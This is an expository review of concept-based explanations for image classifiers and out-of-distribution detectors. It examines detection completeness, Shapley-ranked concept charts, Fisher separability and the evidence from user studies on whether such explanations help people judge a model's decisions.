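# Whether concept-based explanations help people interpret a model's decisions on unfamiliar inputs

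## Concepts, unfamiliar inputs and what counts as help

A concept-based explanation uses features that people can recognise, such as "striped chest" or "furry dog skin", to describe why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, and the explanation is meant to help a person decide what to do with its answer. That decision matters most when the input is unlike the classifier's training data, because the classifier is least reliable there.

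*Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a horse photograph that an image classifier labels "collie". A second program, an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, flags the photograph as unlike the training data. A person who sees both outputs has to decide whether to believe either. The label is wrong, and strictly speaking so is the flag, since horses are among the 50 kinds of animal in the training data. Yet a person who heeds the flag and rejects the label avoids the classifier's error. The paper's method adds a bar chart comparing how strongly the photograph shows a handful of concepts with the usual values for collies.

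### Concept vectors and concept scores

A neural network turns an image into an answer through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The numbers at one chosen layer are the input's internal representation, written φ(x) for an input x. In the networks that Choi and colleagues study, that layer holds a separate list for every patch of the image. A concept vector c is a list of the same length that stands for one concept. It marks a direction, so its own length is fixed at 1. The concept score of a patch is the inner product of the two lists:

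⟨φ(x), c⟩ = φ₁c₁ + φ₂c₂ + φ₃c₃ + …

Suppose a patch had only two numbers, (3, 4). It would score 3 on the concept (1, 0) and 5 on the concept (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction as the patch. To score a whole image, Choi and colleagues take the largest value over all patches, ignoring the sign.

Doubling every number in the representation doubles every concept score computed this way, although no direction has changed. Because the calculation discards the sign, a patch that points directly away from the concept vector scores as high as one that points along it. Interpreting a high score as "this image shows furry dog skin" therefore relies on an assumption, common in this literature, that the concepts people care about correspond to straight-line directions in the representation.

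### Concepts found after training and concepts built in

Choi and colleagues start from an existing classifier. An optimisation procedure searches its internal representation for useful directions (100 in the collie example), and nobody names them in advance. The researchers labelled concept 54 "furry dog skin" after looking at example patches. Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, use a newer method for medical images. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each internal representation as a sum of a few directions from a large set, and use those directions as concept vectors.

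Searching for concepts after training leaves the classifier unchanged, but the classifier may never have learned the concept a person would want to see. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem with knee X-rays in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. When they used a linear formula to read ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, out of an ordinary network, the root-mean-square error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for networks trained to predict those concepts.

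Such networks are called concept bottleneck models (CBMs). One part, g, maps the input to values for a fixed set of concepts that people chose and annotated beforehand. Another part, f, computes the answer from those values alone, so the output is f(g(x)). A user can therefore intervene by correcting a concept's value. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can change that value, and f recomputes the severity grade. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that misses a sparrow's striped chest and names the wrong species, then names the right one once the user switches "striped chest" on. Users have limited patience for making corrections, which is one reason to set a fixed limit per input, as *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study of CBMs,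 does.

An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the knee or the bird. It helps only if the model's "bone spur" value tracks actual bone spurs, but *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The annotations can also be imprecise. The standard bird dataset applies them to whole species, so, as Bogani and colleagues point out, a bird photographed from behind may still carry the label for a striped breast.

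When concepts are found after training, the classifier does not compute its answer from the concept scores, so a person can read the scores but cannot directly correct the answer by changing them.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Nobody can check this directly for a single photograph, so a detector computes a score S(x), usually from the classifier's output or internal representation, and flags the input as OOD when S(x) falls below a threshold γ. The simplest score is the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any class. Chhetri and colleagues compute a concept-based score by adding the predicted class's combined concept vector to the internal representation and measuring how much the output for that class changes. They hypothesize that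 it changes more for OOD inputs, so their detector flags high scores instead of low ones. Inputs that a detector flags are called detected-OOD and the rest detected-ID, whether or not the detector is right.

Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Draw one ID input x and one OOD input x′ at random; then

AUROC = the probability that S(x) > S(x′).

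AUROC is 50% for random guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to what a user will experience. Chhetri and colleagues report an AUROC of 95.3% on tissue slides, the best among the detectors they compared. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the detector also accepted about 23% of out-of-distribution images.

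False alarms are also a problem. Suppose, for illustration, that one slide in a hundred is OOD. Out of 10,000 slides, this detector would flag about 77 of the 100 OOD ones and about 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so roughly six flags in seven would be mistakes. A person reading explanations of the flags would mostly be reading explanations of errors, and would need the explanations to help them spot those errors.

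### Unfamiliar to whom?

So far, "unfamiliar" has meant new to the model. An input can also be new to the person, and it can easily be new to one but not the other. Choi and colleagues draw some of their OOD test images from a collection of photographs of places, which are foreign to a classifier of 50 animals but show ordinary scenes that anybody can recognise. Similarly, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) treats younger defendants as OOD for a model trained to predict reoffending in older ones, though a young defendant is not strange to a participant.

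The reverse case occurs in a study by Bogani and colleagues, who asked lay people to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows. They chose this task because participants would know little about it. The photographs came from the model's own test set, so they were new to the participants but not to the model.

Results from one kind of experiment are little guide to the other. Someone looking at a street scene labelled "collie" already knows enough to reject the label, so an explanation only has to avoid interfering with that judgement. If they are looking at a sparrow they don't recognise, they lack that knowledge, but the explanation may supply it because the model is usually right about sparrows. A lay person looking at one of the retinal diseases that Chhetri and colleagues held out of training is in the worst position, because neither the person nor the model has seen the disease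 before.

### Four kinds of help, and two things that resemble help

An explanation provides the most modest kind of help, simulatability, when it lets a person predict the model's output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes a test of this called forward simulation. A person sees an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, whether or not that output is true. For the horse photograph, a person passes by answering "collie", as the model did.

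To notice an error, the same person must also recognize that "collie" is wrong. A detector adds a second output that can be wrong, and both outputs can be wrong at once, as with the horse photograph.

Appropriate reliance is a matter of acting on the difference. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments on it and adopt a definition with two halves: people must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and must then follow the one and override the other. To measure it, an experimenter can ask for an answer before showing the model's advice and again afterwards. Two ratios follow, which Schemmer and colleagues defined in 2023 and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces:

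- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person began wrong and the model was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person began right and the model was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

Suppose a participant switches to the AI's correct advice in 8 of 10 cases where their first answer was wrong, and keeps their correct first answer in 4 of 10 cases where the AI's advice was wrong. Relative AI reliance is then 0.8 and relative self-reliance is 0.4. An explanation that only makes people more compliant will raise the first ratio and lower the second, and a single combined figure can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, with no sign that people had become better at telling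 right advice from wrong. Relative self-reliance is the more important ratio on OOD inputs, where models make more mistakes.

The most demanding standard is the accuracy of person and model together, which Liu and colleagues call complementary performance when it beats both the person alone and the model alone. If a person scores 70% unaided and the model scores 80%, a person who always copies the model gains ten points without using any judgement, but the pair only matches the model, so there is no complementary performance. When a task has two possible answers, rejecting a wrong one yields the right one, so Liu and colleagues can equate accuracy with the share of cases in which people agree with correct predictions and disagree with wrong ones. In a task with 50 possible animals, however, a person who rejects "collie" still has 49 to choose from.

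Researchers often measure satisfaction and trust as well, but neither is enough to show that an explanation helped. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) sort the outcomes of 97 user studies into trust, understanding, usability (which includes satisfaction) and the joint performance of people and AI. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is something a person does. Raees and Papangelis note that people may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may trust one merely because it agrees with them. Liu and colleagues found that their interactive explanations felt useful to people but did not help them. For a flagged input, the right response may be to trust the classifier less, in which case a good explanation would lower the trust score.

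*Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of defects in manufactured products, asked participants whether a prediction looked correct and whether its explanation helped. An explanation counted as effective only if the participant found it at least partly helpful and judged the prediction correctly, and as misleading if the participant found it helpful but judged the prediction incorrectly.

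### What kinds of evidence there are

Doshi-Velez and Kim divide evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do. In application-grounded evaluation, experts carry out all or part of the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. In human-grounded evaluation, people who need no special training do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Instead of measuring how much an explanation helps someone, it uses a proxy, a number computed from the model and the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but also accept their use for methods that are not yet mature. Rong and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a fifth of evaluations of explainable AI involve human subjects.

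Application-grounded evidence would answer the question most directly, but it is the scarcest kind. In Chhetri and colleagues' study, a blinded clinician described what groups of high-scoring images had in common and picked out the OOD image that didn't belong. This test addresses whether the concepts are recognisable, but not whether they would help a clinician make better decisions. It also relies on one person's judgement, reported without numbers.

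Human-grounded experiments are more common, but each tends to leave out part of the question. Bogani and colleagues tested concept explanations and interventions with several hundred people, on inputs from the model's own test set. Liu and colleagues tested people on out-of-distribution inputs, but their explanations did not use concepts. The study of product defects comes closer than either because it showed people concept explanations of abnormal items, but it had 32 participants and relied on their own judgment of what was helpful. Nearly all the participants in these studies were laypeople, as were those in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

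The main evidence on explanations of an OOD detector's decisions is functionally grounded. Choi and colleagues report two proxy measures: how much of the detector's performance remains when it receives only the information the concept scores preserve, and how far apart the concept scores of detected-ID and detected-OOD inputs are. They ran no study with people, although they call such a study the ultimate way to evaluate explanations. Their reason is fair, since a person can judge a classifier's "collie" label by comparing the image with what a collie should look like, but needs some idea of everything the training data contained to judge an OOD flag. An experimenter can hardly find out whether someone has that idea by showing them a few photographs.

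## How concept scores explain an out-of-distribution decision

Researchers first developed concept-based explanations for classifiers, to show why an image received one label rather than another. An out-of-distribution detector decides whether an image resembles the training data, so its decisions need a different explanation. Choi and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first method for explaining such decisions in terms people can understand. They doubted that the most popular kind of explanation, highlighting the pixels that influenced an output, would be enough, because the highlighted pixels may look the same for in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

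The method treats the detector as a black box, so it can be used with detectors that work in quite different ways. It first searches for a set of concepts whose scores preserve the information the detector relies on, then ranks those concepts to choose the few worth showing to a user.

### Rebuilding the representation

The search extends an idea that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) applied to classifiers in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It first splits the classifier in two at a chosen layer. The first part, φ, turns an image x into an internal representation φ(x), and the second part, h, turns that representation into a probability for each class. The classifier's full output is h(φ(x)). Many detectors compute their score from the representation, the output or both.

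The representation is a table with one row for each patch of the image and d numbers in each row. Choi and colleagues place m concept vectors side by side in a matrix C and multiply:

v(x) = φ(x) C

The result again has one row per patch, but only one column per concept, and each entry is one patch's score for one concept. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network layer with 49 patches and 512 numbers per patch. With 100 concepts, the multiplication would reduce the layer's 25,088 numbers to 4,900.

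That reduction discards information, and the detector may have needed it. To find out, a small neural network g takes the concept scores and rebuilds the full representation as well as it can:

φ̂(x) = g(v(x))

The second half of the classifier then runs on φ̂(x) instead of φ(x), with nothing else changed, and the detector computes its score from the result. This version of the detector receives only what g could rebuild from the concept scores. If it performs about as well as the original, the concept scores must contain most of what the detector uses.

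Yeh and colleagues called this property completeness. They measured it for a classifier by comparing the rebuilt version's accuracy with the original's, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. One of their examples shows why a set of relevant concepts can still be a poor explanation. Suppose a model answers "yes" whenever an odd number of features are present, and each feature is present half the time. Someone who knows whether each feature but one is present can do no better than guess, so the completeness of that set is 0, and adding the last feature raises it to 1.

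### Detection completeness

For a detector, Choi and colleagues replace accuracy with AUROC:

detection completeness = (rebuilt AUROC − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

The rebuilt AUROC is the highest that any choice of g can achieve, and the 0.5 stands for random guessing. If the original detector has an AUROC of 0.90 and the rebuilt one 0.85, detection completeness is

(0.85 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.40 = 0.875.

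A value of 0 means the rebuilt detector performs no better than chance, and a value of 1 means it performs as well as the original. The value can exceed 1 because the rebuilt detector may outperform the original on a particular dataset.

High detection completeness does not guarantee that the rebuilt detector makes the same decisions as the original. AUROC measures the proportion of pairs of one ID and one OOD image that a detector ranks correctly, regardless of which pairs they are. If two detectors with an AUROC of 0.90 each got a different tenth of the pairs wrong, they would disagree about a fifth of all pairs, yet detection completeness would be 1. This matters to a user who wants to know why the original detector flagged a particular photograph, because the rebuilt one may have treated that photograph differently.

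### What the search rewards

Choi and colleagues learn the concept vectors and g together, while the classifier and the detector stay fixed. The search maximises

E[log h_y(φ̂(x))] + λ_expl R − λ_norm J_norm − λ_mse J_mse + λ_sep J_sep

where E stands for an average over ID images and each λ is a weight that the researchers choose. The terms do the following:

- The first term is the logarithm of the probability that the rebuilt classifier gives to the true label y. It keeps the classifier working when it runs on concept scores.
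- R comes from Yeh and colleagues. It rewards concept vectors that lie close to their most similar image patches, and penalises concept vectors that resemble one another. The hope is that the patches for one concept will look alike, so that a person can name what they share.
- J_norm is the average squared distance between the original representation and the rebuilt one.
- J_mse is the average squared difference between the original detector's score and the rebuilt detector's score, computed on ID images and on OOD images and then added together.
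- J_sep is concept separability, which rewards concepts whose scores differ between detected-ID and detected-OOD images.

J_mse partly addresses the objection about individual photographs, because it compares the two detectors image by image. Its weight ranged from 0.1 for one detector to 100 million for another, because detectors produce scores on very different scales.

Both J_mse and J_sep also require OOD images for training, but nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a model has not seen. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and use an unrelated collection of photographs as a substitute.

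### How much of the detector survives

Their experiments used Inception-V3, a widely used image classifier, which identified 50 kinds of animal with 92.13% accuracy. For the auxiliary OOD images, the researchers sampled 30,000 everyday photographs from MSCOCO after removing any that showed one of the 50 animals. They tested on three other collections: Places and SUN, which show scenes, and Textures. The search learned 100 concepts in each run.

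They explained five detectors. MSP (maximum softmax probability) uses the highest class probability as its score, and ODIN and Generalized ODIN refine that approach. Energy combines the raw class scores that the network later turns into probabilities. Mahalanobis measures how far the internal representation is from those typical of each class. The table gives detection completeness with Places as the source of OOD images.

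| Detector | Concepts learned for the classifier alone | With J_norm and J_mse | With J_sep as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.947 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.951 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.951 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.965 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.950 | 0.961 |

The first column of numbers is for the method of Yeh and colleagues, which ignores the detector. Its concepts worked very well for the classifier, with a classification completeness between 0.977 and 0.990, but poorly for the detectors. If the Energy detector's original AUROC were 0.90, for example, a completeness of 0.671 would mean a drop to about 0.77, and 0.943 a drop to only about 0.88. The difference was larger on Textures, where Energy's completeness was 0.557 with the classifier's concepts and 0.936 with the full objective.

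The way the Energy score is calculated may partly explain why it had the lowest starting figure on all three test collections. Adding the same amount to every raw class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged. If the only goal is to get the labels right, g can therefore shift all the raw scores equally without reducing accuracy. The Energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the raw scores' exponentials, so every such shift changes it.

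Detection completeness is defined by the best possible g, but the training procedure learns g along with the concepts, and the classifier-only objective does not train g to preserve the detector's score. Part of the gap in the table may therefore come from how g was trained rather than from the concepts. Adding J_sep alone, which acts directly on the concept vectors and not on g, raised Energy's completeness from 0.671 to 0.779, which suggests that the concepts do matter. J_norm and J_mse, which train both g and the concepts, raised it to 0.965.

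The choice of auxiliary images made little difference. When Choi and colleagues replaced MSCOCO with heavily altered copies of the animal photographs, Energy's completeness on Places fell from 0.943 to 0.940, though classification completeness fell more, from 0.980 to 0.955. They tested this with one detector and the same three test collections, so the result is weak evidence about cases such as a hospital scanner that starts producing images with a new kind of fault.

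High completeness is best understood as a minimum requirement for these explanations to help people. If the concept scores had lost most of the information the detector uses, a chart of those scores could hardly explain its decisions. The scores were highly complete, but that doesn't show whether a person can learn anything from them.

### Choosing which concepts to show

A user cannot take in 100 concepts at once, so Choi and colleagues rank them with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Let η(T) be the detection completeness achieved with a set of concepts T, computed on images that the classifier assigns to one particular class. The Shapley value of a concept c is then

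Σ [η(T ∪ {c}) − η(T)] / (m · B(m−1, |T|))

where the sum runs over every set T that leaves out c, |T| is the number of concepts in T, and B(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. In effect, the formula adds the concepts in every possible order and averages how much completeness rises when c joins.

Suppose there are only two concepts. For images labelled "collie", "furry dog skin" alone gives a completeness of 0.6, "oval dog face" alone gives 0.4, and both together give 0.8. Fur adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The face adds 0.4 or 0.2, so its value is 0.3. The two values add up to 0.8, the completeness of both concepts together. With 100 concepts, about 6 × 10²⁹ sets leave out any given one, so in practice a ranking has to rely on estimates.

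Concepts are ranked for each class rather than each image, so the chart shows the same top concepts for every photograph labelled "collie". These are the concepts that matter for photographs with that label in general. If the detector flagged a photograph because of something unusual, such as a lens flare, the chart may not include the concept that responded to the flare.

The concepts that explain the detector's decision can also differ from those that explain the label. For images labelled "buffalo", Choi and colleagues found that the classifier-only method picked many of the same concepts for both. When their own search took the detector into account, one set of concepts was important for the label and a distinct set for the detector. Someone who knows why the model labels an image "buffalo" may therefore still not know why the detector rejects a buffalo image.

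### What the user sees

The user sees a bar chart of the top five concepts, with two bars for each. One bar shows the new image's concept score. The other shows the in-distribution (ID) profile, which is the average score of the images that the classifier put in the same class and the detector correctly accepted as ID. Example patches illustrate each concept. Where the new image's scores match the profile, the model represents the image as typical of its predicted class.

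Choi and colleagues illustrate this with four randomly selected images, all labelled "collie" and judged by the Energy detector. The detector judges two of them correctly. It accepts a photograph of a collie, whose bars resemble the profile, and flags an image from Places, whose bars do not. A user who can see the photographs already knows which one shows a collie, so the chart is mainly useful as reassurance that the detector's decision goes with features such as fur and face shape, and not with something incidental in the background.

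Concept scores can also give a user reason to doubt the detector. In the chart, the two most important concepts for images labelled "dolphin" are "dolphin-like skin" and "wavy surface of the sea". A user could reasonably suspect that the detector might wrongly flag a dolphin in an indoor pool as out-of-distribution, or fail to flag a picture of open water. Only a test on such pictures could confirm this.

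The third collie example is an image from Places that the detector wrongly accepts. Its score for "furry dog skin" is as high as a typical collie's, and according to Choi and colleagues the image does contain fur. They conclude that some errors are understandable mistakes that call for further reasoning, and not a reason to discard the detector. A user could fairly conclude that the image resembles a collie in a respect the model can measure, and that acceptance is therefore weak evidence that the label is right. The claim that the fur caused the acceptance is still a guess, because nobody removed the fur from the image, or lowered its score, to see whether the detector would then reject it. It's also unclear from the chart how serious the mistake is, since an image counts as OOD here because of the collection it came from, even if it contains something very like a dog.

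The last example is the horse labelled "collie", which the detector flags. Its bars differ clearly from the collie profile, so a user has good reason to reject the label. But the difference has at least two possible explanations. The image might be unlike anything in the training data, or it might show a familiar kind of animal that the classifier mislabelled. The profile can't distinguish between these because it describes only what collies look like to the model. Here the classifier mislabelled a familiar animal, and Choi and colleagues report that such mistakes are the most common reason for detector failures.

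They also suggest comparing the image with the profile for horses. The important concepts there are "round brown body" and "brown oval face of horse", and this horse is an outlier on those too. They infer that the training set may need more varied horses, for instance some with black and white hair. This is useful to a developer but less useful to someone deciding whether to trust the label "collie", because choosing the horse profile requires knowing that the animal is a horse, and anyone who knows that can already reject the label.

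### What the bars leave out

The completeness figures are based on much more information than the bar chart shows. The network g receives the score of every patch on every concept, including its sign and position, which would be 4,900 scores in the example above. The chart has only five bars, each showing the largest score for one concept, without its sign. The published completeness of 0.943 for Energy applies to the full set of scores rather than the five bars the user sees.

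The way g uses those scores is also hidden. It has a layer of 500 artificial neurons and can use combinations of scores that no person would think to look for, such as a faint response to one concept in a corner together with a negative response to another in the centre. It can also fill in details that the scores leave out, because it learns in training which representations usually go with which scores. High completeness therefore shows that a neural network can recover the detector's behaviour from the concept scores, but not that a person can do so from a chart. Yeh and colleagues similarly warned that if a classifier's concepts have very high completeness but make no sense to people, the classifier may be relying on features that are hard to explain.

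Short bars can be misread. Yeh and colleagues treat a large inner product as a sign that a patch is close to a concept, but they take a value below some threshold to mean only that the patch is not close, so they cut off low values before using the scores. Choi and colleagues apply no such cut-off to the scores in their chart. When a flagged photograph has short bars for both fur and face, a user may read too much into a slight difference in their lengths, which may mean nothing.

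The profile is also an average, so it does not show how much ordinary images vary. Suppose collies average 0.8 on "furry dog skin" and a new image scores 0.6. The two bars would look the same whether most collies score between 0.5 and 1.1, which would make the new score unremarkable, or nearly all score between 0.75 and 0.85, which would make it very unusual.

### Why there was no study with people

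Choi and colleagues did not run an experiment that could have shown whether any of this matters in practice. They said this was because judging a detector requires an understanding of the whole training distribution.

This is a good reason to doubt that lay participants could rate a detector's overall reliability, but it doesn't rule out more modest experiments. Participants could look at the bars and the profile, with the flag hidden, and predict whether the detector flagged the image. Or they could decide whether to accept the label "collie", once with the chart and once with the flag alone. The experimenter can score the predictions against the detector's output and the decisions against the true label, without knowing what participants believe about the training data.

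In the closest test in this line of work, Yeh and colleagues generated artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the correct answer. They used their own method and four alternatives to find five concepts in a classifier, then showed 20 people the ten image patches closest to each concept and asked which shape the patches had in common. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the researchers' own method, and an average of 2.75 to 3.875 with the alternatives. This shows that people can recognise concepts from example patches when the concepts are simple shapes. However, the participants did not have to judge a model's decision, and a label such as "furry dog skin" is more open to disagreement than "cross".

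### Later methods

Several later methods address weaknesses in the chart. *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single profile with several prototypes per class, because the model may represent close-up and distant photographs of flamingos quite differently even when both are normal. It also measures how much each concept contributed to the prediction, not just how strongly it is present. Subtracting the prototype from the new image's values shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. In one flamingo photograph, it used "red color" less than usual and "water" more.

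How much an image differs from the prototypes is also its OOD score, and the calculation can account for normal variation. The explanation and the decision therefore come from the same numbers, with no network like g between them. Dreyer and colleagues evaluate the prototypes on criteria such as faithfulness and stability, which they compute without people.

Chhetri and colleagues also compute their detector's score from concepts, but they first combine the 20 concepts most typical of the predicted class, so the score alone does not show which of them was missing from a flagged image. To explain individual cases, they look for images that the classifier labels with high confidence even though a concept typical of that class is almost inactive.

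Other researchers show whole training images instead of concepts. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) retrieves the most similar training images from the predicted class and from each of the other classes. If even the closest matches look nothing like the new image, a user can conclude that the training data does not support the prediction. According to the paper, this reduces over-reliance on the model. The paper illustrates the method with case studies, which cannot show that people's behavior has changed.

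*STOOD-X methodology* (2025) combines similar training images with pictures of the features that the model responded to. It presents unfamiliar features to users as an open question and uses their judgement to help resolve doubtful cases. The lack of evidence about users therefore matters more, because the system's performance depends on how well people answer that question.

Only two of these later studies appear to have shown their explanations to people. Chhetri and colleagues showed theirs to a single clinician. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, the study of product defects, had 32 participants, all graduate students or researchers, who gave 582 responses. Its system, CONVAD, lists the concepts that most influenced its decision, such as "surface discontinuity" on a hazelnut, and highlights the suspicious area. The study compared CONVAD with Anomaly-OV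 and AnomalyGPT, which describe defects in generated text.

By the study's own definitions, CONVAD's explanations were effective in 73.5% of responses and misleading in 3.1%. The figures were 60.7% and 11.7% for Anomaly-OV, and 33.2% and 18.4% for AnomalyGPT. These results are encouraging for concepts compared with generated text, but they are hard to interpret. Every participant saw an explanation, so the study did not test whether concepts are better than a flag alone. The three systems also mostly explained different images, and Anomaly-OV's explanations had no highlighted area.

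The systems also differed in accuracy, and the researchers did not correct for this. If a participant always answers that the prediction looks correct and the explanation is partly helpful, their responses count as effective whenever the system is right. A more accurate system therefore gets a better score even if its explanations are no better.

The defects also differ from the unfamiliar images in the collie example because they are small flaws in familiar objects, and CONVAD learns from real or artificially generated examples of defects. For defects that its concepts miss, a second branch compares image features with those of normal products. In tests on one standard collection, the concepts drove the decision in about 88% to 91% of cases and the second branch in the rest. The concept list explains only the concept branch, so it helps users least with the defects that are most unfamiliar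 to the model.

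## What class separability measures and what a reader sees

A bar chart of concept scores can explain why a detector flagged an image only if flagged and accepted images have different bars. If a flagged photograph labelled "collie" has the same bars as an ordinary collie, the user learns nothing about why the detector rejected it, however complete the concepts are. When Choi and colleagues charted their four collie images with concepts learned for the classifier alone, the bars for accepted and flagged images were not very different. They therefore also search for concepts with high separability, a measure that compares the distance between the two groups' scores with the spread inside each group.

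### Fisher's idea

Suppose accepted images average 0.8 on "furry dog skin" and flagged ones average 0.3. The 0.5 difference is large if scores rarely differ from their group's average by more than 0.1, but small if they often differ by 1. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method for telling groups apart, extends this comparison to many measurements at once. It finds the weighted sum of the measurements that puts the groups' averages furthest apart relative to the spread within the groups.

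For each image, Choi and colleagues collect the concept scores into a list v, with one number per concept. Let μ_in be the average list for detected-ID images and μ_out the average for detected-OOD images. The within-class scatter matrix adds up how far individual images lie from their own group's average:

S_w = Σ (v − μ_in)(v − μ_in)ᵀ + Σ (v − μ_out)(v − μ_out)ᵀ

The first sum runs over detected-ID images and the second over detected-OOD images, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The result is a square table whose diagonal holds the total squared deviation for each concept. Each of the other entries covers a pair of concepts, and is positive when images that score high for their group on one concept also tend to score high for their group on the other.

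The between-class scatter matrix depends only on the difference between the averages, d = μ_in − μ_out:

S_b = d dᵀ

Separability is J = tr(S_w⁻¹ S_b), where tr, the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. The trace of a product stays the same when its last factor moves to the front, so

J = tr(S_w⁻¹ d dᵀ) = tr(dᵀ S_w⁻¹ d) = dᵀ S_w⁻¹ d

The last step holds because dᵀ S_w⁻¹ d is a single number. With one concept, J is the squared difference between the averages divided by the total squared deviation. With several, J is the largest ratio that Fisher's method can get from any weighted sum of the scores, and the weights S_w⁻¹ d achieve it. J therefore measures how well the groups separate for someone who combines all the scores with these optimal weights.

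Adding a concept can never lower J, because the best weighted sum can give the new concept a weight of zero. The full set of 100 concepts therefore separates the groups at least as well as the five in the chart, and possibly much better. Choi and colleagues pick those five for their contribution to detection completeness, so the chart may not show the concepts that make J high.

They also compute J separately for each predicted class, using only images that received that label. This is closer to the user's situation. For example, fur might separate animal photographs from street scenes in general. But if the street scenes that the classifier mistakes for collies are the ones containing something furry, fur might not separate accepted "collies" from flagged ones.

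### The link to overlap

J is closely related to the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two probability distributions overlap. If p and q are the distributions of concept scores in the two groups, the distance is

D = −ln ∫ √(p(v) q(v)) dv

D is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Choi and colleagues point out that D equals J times a constant if the scores in both groups have Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, meaning the same spreads and correlations. The constant is 1/8 if J uses the average scatter per image instead of the total.

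The distance matters because it limits the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any rule could achieve when guessing an image's group from its scores. For two groups of equal size, the Bayes error is at most ½e^(−D), where D is the distance, so this upper limit falls as the distance grows. Choi and colleagues call the distance itself an upper bound on the error, which can't be exactly right, because the distance is 0 when the groups overlap completely and the error is at its highest.

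The Gaussian assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, because each concept score is a maximum of absolute values and can't be negative. Flagged images may also have little in common except that the detector rejected them, in which case their scores probably vary more than those of accepted collies.

When the assumption fails, J can be low even when a reader would notice the difference at once. Suppose accepted images score about 0.8 on some concept, while half the flagged images score 0.2 and the other half 1.4. Both groups average 0.8, so J for that concept alone is 0, but every flagged image would have a bar clearly too short or too long for the profile.

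### The same bars with a different J

J can also change a great deal while the bars stay the same. The example below follows from the formula but does not come from Choi and colleagues. It uses the average scatter to keep the numbers readable, so the entries of the table are ordinary variances and covariances.

Suppose accepted "collies" average 0.8 on "furry dog skin" and 0.5 on "oval dog face", while flagged ones average 0.3 and 0.4. Then d = (0.5, 0.1). Let the variance within each group be 0.04 for fur and 0.01 for face, which gives standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. If the two scores are uncorrelated within each group, each concept contributes separately:

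J = 0.5² / 0.04 + 0.1² / 0.01 = 6.25 + 1 = 7.25

Now suppose that the scores have a correlation r within each group, perhaps because close-up photographs raise both. The differences between the averages are 2.5 and 1 standard deviations, and inverting the covariance table gives

J = (2.5² + 1² − 2r × 2.5 × 1) / (1 − r²)

With r = 0.9, J is 2.75 / 0.19, or about 14.5. The table shows a few other values, along with the lowest possible error rate if the scores are Gaussian and the groups are the same size.

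| Correlation within each group | J | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 61.8 | under 0.01% |
| 0 | 7.25 | 8.9% |
| 0.4 | 6.25 | 10.6% |
| 0.9 | 14.5 | 2.9% |

Each concept has the same averages and the same spread in every row. Even with error bars, which the published charts lack, a bar chart could show only those averages and spreads. The chart would therefore look the same at a correlation of 0.4, where the face score adds nothing to the fur score, as at −0.9, where the two scores together separate the groups almost perfectly.

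The difference matters for individual images. If the scores are uncorrelated, an image that scores 0.6 on fur and 0.5 on face has about a 75% chance of having been accepted by the detector. If the correlation is 0.9, the chance is about 23%. At that correlation, accepted images with an average face score nearly always score close to 0.8 on fur, while flagged images with a face score of 0.5 tend to score about 0.48, which is closer to 0.6. The best weighted sum even subtracts the face score, although accepted images score higher on it. Someone comparing each bar with its profile would have no reason to count a higher face score as evidence against acceptance.

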